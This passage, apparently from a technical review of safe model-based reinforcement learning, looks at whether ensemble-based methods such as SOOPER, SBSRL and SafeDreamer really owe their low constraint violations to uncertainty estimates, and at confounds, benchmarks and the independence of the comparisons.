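Even a long clean record does not show that the ensemble was responsible for it. Each of the other likely causes calls for its own comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
| --- | --- |
| Prior data or a safe starting policy | Give every method the same data and starting policy |
| A safe fallback policy | Keep the fallback, but remove the spread from the rule that triggers it |
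| Feedback from real cost | Keep the feedback, but remove the spread |
| Slack in the limit | Tighten the limit, and include an agent that ignores cost |
| Slow early learning | Compare methods at equal reward, and include a robot that stands still |

Wendl and colleagues controlled for the prior policy by starting SOOPER and all its baselines from the same one. SOOPER stayed safe on every task and some baselines did not, so the prior alone can't explain SOOPER's safety. One baseline, SAILR, also switches to a backup policy but uses a different rule to decide when. Comparing it with SOOPER only partly controls for the backup policy because the two algorithms differ in other ways, so setting SOOPER's penalty weight to zero is a cleaner test.

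A fallback can also keep violation counts low when the learned policy is bad. *An empirical investigation* warns that a learned controller may come to rely on the safety system around it instead of avoiding violations itself. Studies should therefore report how often the fallback takes over as well as how often the robot fails.

Slack varies greatly between tasks. In the results of Ji and colleagues, an agent trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which ignores the constraint, reached 38 times the limit on a task where a four-legged robot must not run too fast. On DoggoPush1, where a different four-legged robot pushes a box, it reached only 1.31 times the limit. Any change that lowered this figure by a quarter, even by slowing the robot down, would satisfy the constraint. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, has an adjustable limit, which makes it easier to check whether a method keeps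 its advantage when there is no slack.

An agent can also keep its cost low by doing very little. Across Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments, Ray and colleagues found that a Lagrangian version of PPO reduced the cost above the limit by about 97% compared with plain PPO, but earned only 24% of plain PPO's return. Ji and colleagues found that the PCPO algorithm had zero cost on DoggoGoal1, but its reward was also zero to two decimal places.

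The most direct evidence for the ensemble is that Vignola and colleagues found SBSRL safer when the limit applied to every ensemble member than when it applied only to the mean. Both versions had the same prior data and the same kind of policy training. The comparison shows that extra caution helped, but not that the ensemble's spread made the agent cautious in the right states. To test that, one could replace the spread with a constant penalty of the same average size, or shuffle the spread values among states. If the agent stayed equally safe at the same reward, the spread would add little beyond a general safety margin.

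### SafeDreamer: low cost without an ensemble

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) achieved very low costs with a single recurrent world model rather than an ensemble of dynamics models. Neither its objective nor its constraint includes a measure of disagreement.

One version plans at every decision. It simulates 500 sequences of 15 actions, scales each sequence's predicted cost up to a full episode, and compares the result with the limit. For a 1,000-step episode and a limit of 2, the predicted cost of 15 steps must be below 0.03. It then refines the sequences much as the robust cross-entropy planner does, but with one model. Another version trains a policy inside the model, using an augmented Lagrangian method as LAMBDA does.

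On five camera-based Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the version of SafeDreamer with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and had 94.3% lower cost after 2 million steps. SafeDreamer achieved this without estimating model uncertainty, whereas LAMBDA is pessimistic over five sampled models. This does not show that uncertainty estimates are useless, because SafeDreamer also builds on a newer world model, DreamerV3, and Huang and colleagues lowered LAMBDA's cost limit from the 25 its designers had used to 2.

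On two tasks without camera images, SafeDreamer also had higher reward and lower cost than MBPPO-Lagrangian, which uses eight ensemble members. But MBPPO-Lagrangian multiplies its cost limit by a factor $\beta$, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.02. With a limit of 2, its simulated rollouts could have an average cost of only 0.04, which may be why its reward stopped rising once its cost had fallen.

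The ablations suggest that the single model's accuracy matters a great deal. Cost failed to fall when camera image reconstruction was removed from the model's training, and it fell further with a larger internal state. Giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost predictor sometimes helped too. The planner's cost limit on these tasks is 2 rather than zero because the predictor returns small positive costs even in completely safe states, so a limit of zero could rule out every plan.

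Further tests compared SafeDreamer with DreamerV3, which has no safety constraint:

| Task | SafeDreamer return | SafeDreamer cost | DreamerV3 return | DreamerV3 cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car-Racing | 763.1 | 0.04 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne | 25.3 | 0.43 | 32.2 | 56.36 |

SafeDreamer kept most of the return on both tasks, so its low cost didn't come from standing still. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, it reached its destination in all ten test drives, but its average cost was 2.2. Each step spent in a collision or off the road adds 1 to the cost, so the car averaged about two unsafe steps per drive.

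The main experiments used five training runs and estimated cost from ten episodes at a time. Ten episodes without a violation would bound the violation rate no lower than 26%. The results are strong evidence that a good world model can make accidents much less frequent, but there are too few episodes to show that accidents are rare enough to satisfy a strict chance constraint.

### Tests with changed dynamics

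Safety Gym's random layouts test whether an agent can avoid obstacles in new positions, but the robot always moves according to the same physics. An ensemble can therefore do well there even if all its members would mispredict the robot's motion on a slippery floor.

The benchmark *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) can change a robot's inertial properties, such as its mass, and disturb its controls and sensor readings. The disturbances are repeatable, so researchers can test every method under the same ones. SOOPER's simulated tasks and two of ActSafe's experiments also change the dynamics. In SOOPER's tests, however, the agent keeps learning after the change, and its prior policy was trained to tolerate such a mismatch.

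A harder test would be to freeze the policy and the ensemble, change the friction or the load, and record whether the spread of the ensemble's predictions rises before the first violation. Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor experiment came closest, but it measured prediction error rather than violations of a safety constraint.

### Who ran the comparison

Most recent comparisons of ensemble methods come from the developers of one of the methods. The papers on ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL share several authors, so SBSRL's favourable comparison with SOOPER does not independently replicate the results of either. Frauenknecht and colleagues compared their own filter, UPSi, with another group's filter, X-MPSC, but tuned only UPSi to the tasks. Ji and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, but none of the algorithms in their results tables learns a dynamics model.

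Their results still show why replication matters, because they include several implementations of the same algorithms. On PointGoal1, the Lagrangian version of PPO averaged 1.50 times the cost limit in their library and 0.77 times in an older one, so whether the algorithm counts as safe depends on the implementation. A related algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian, averaged 2.38 times the limit on a humanoid speed task in their library, although they write that all the safe algorithms met the limit on such tasks. Two older implementations of it averaged 0.79 and 0.01 times the limit, but the second earned only 5% of plain PPO's reward, so its humanoid probably hardly moved.
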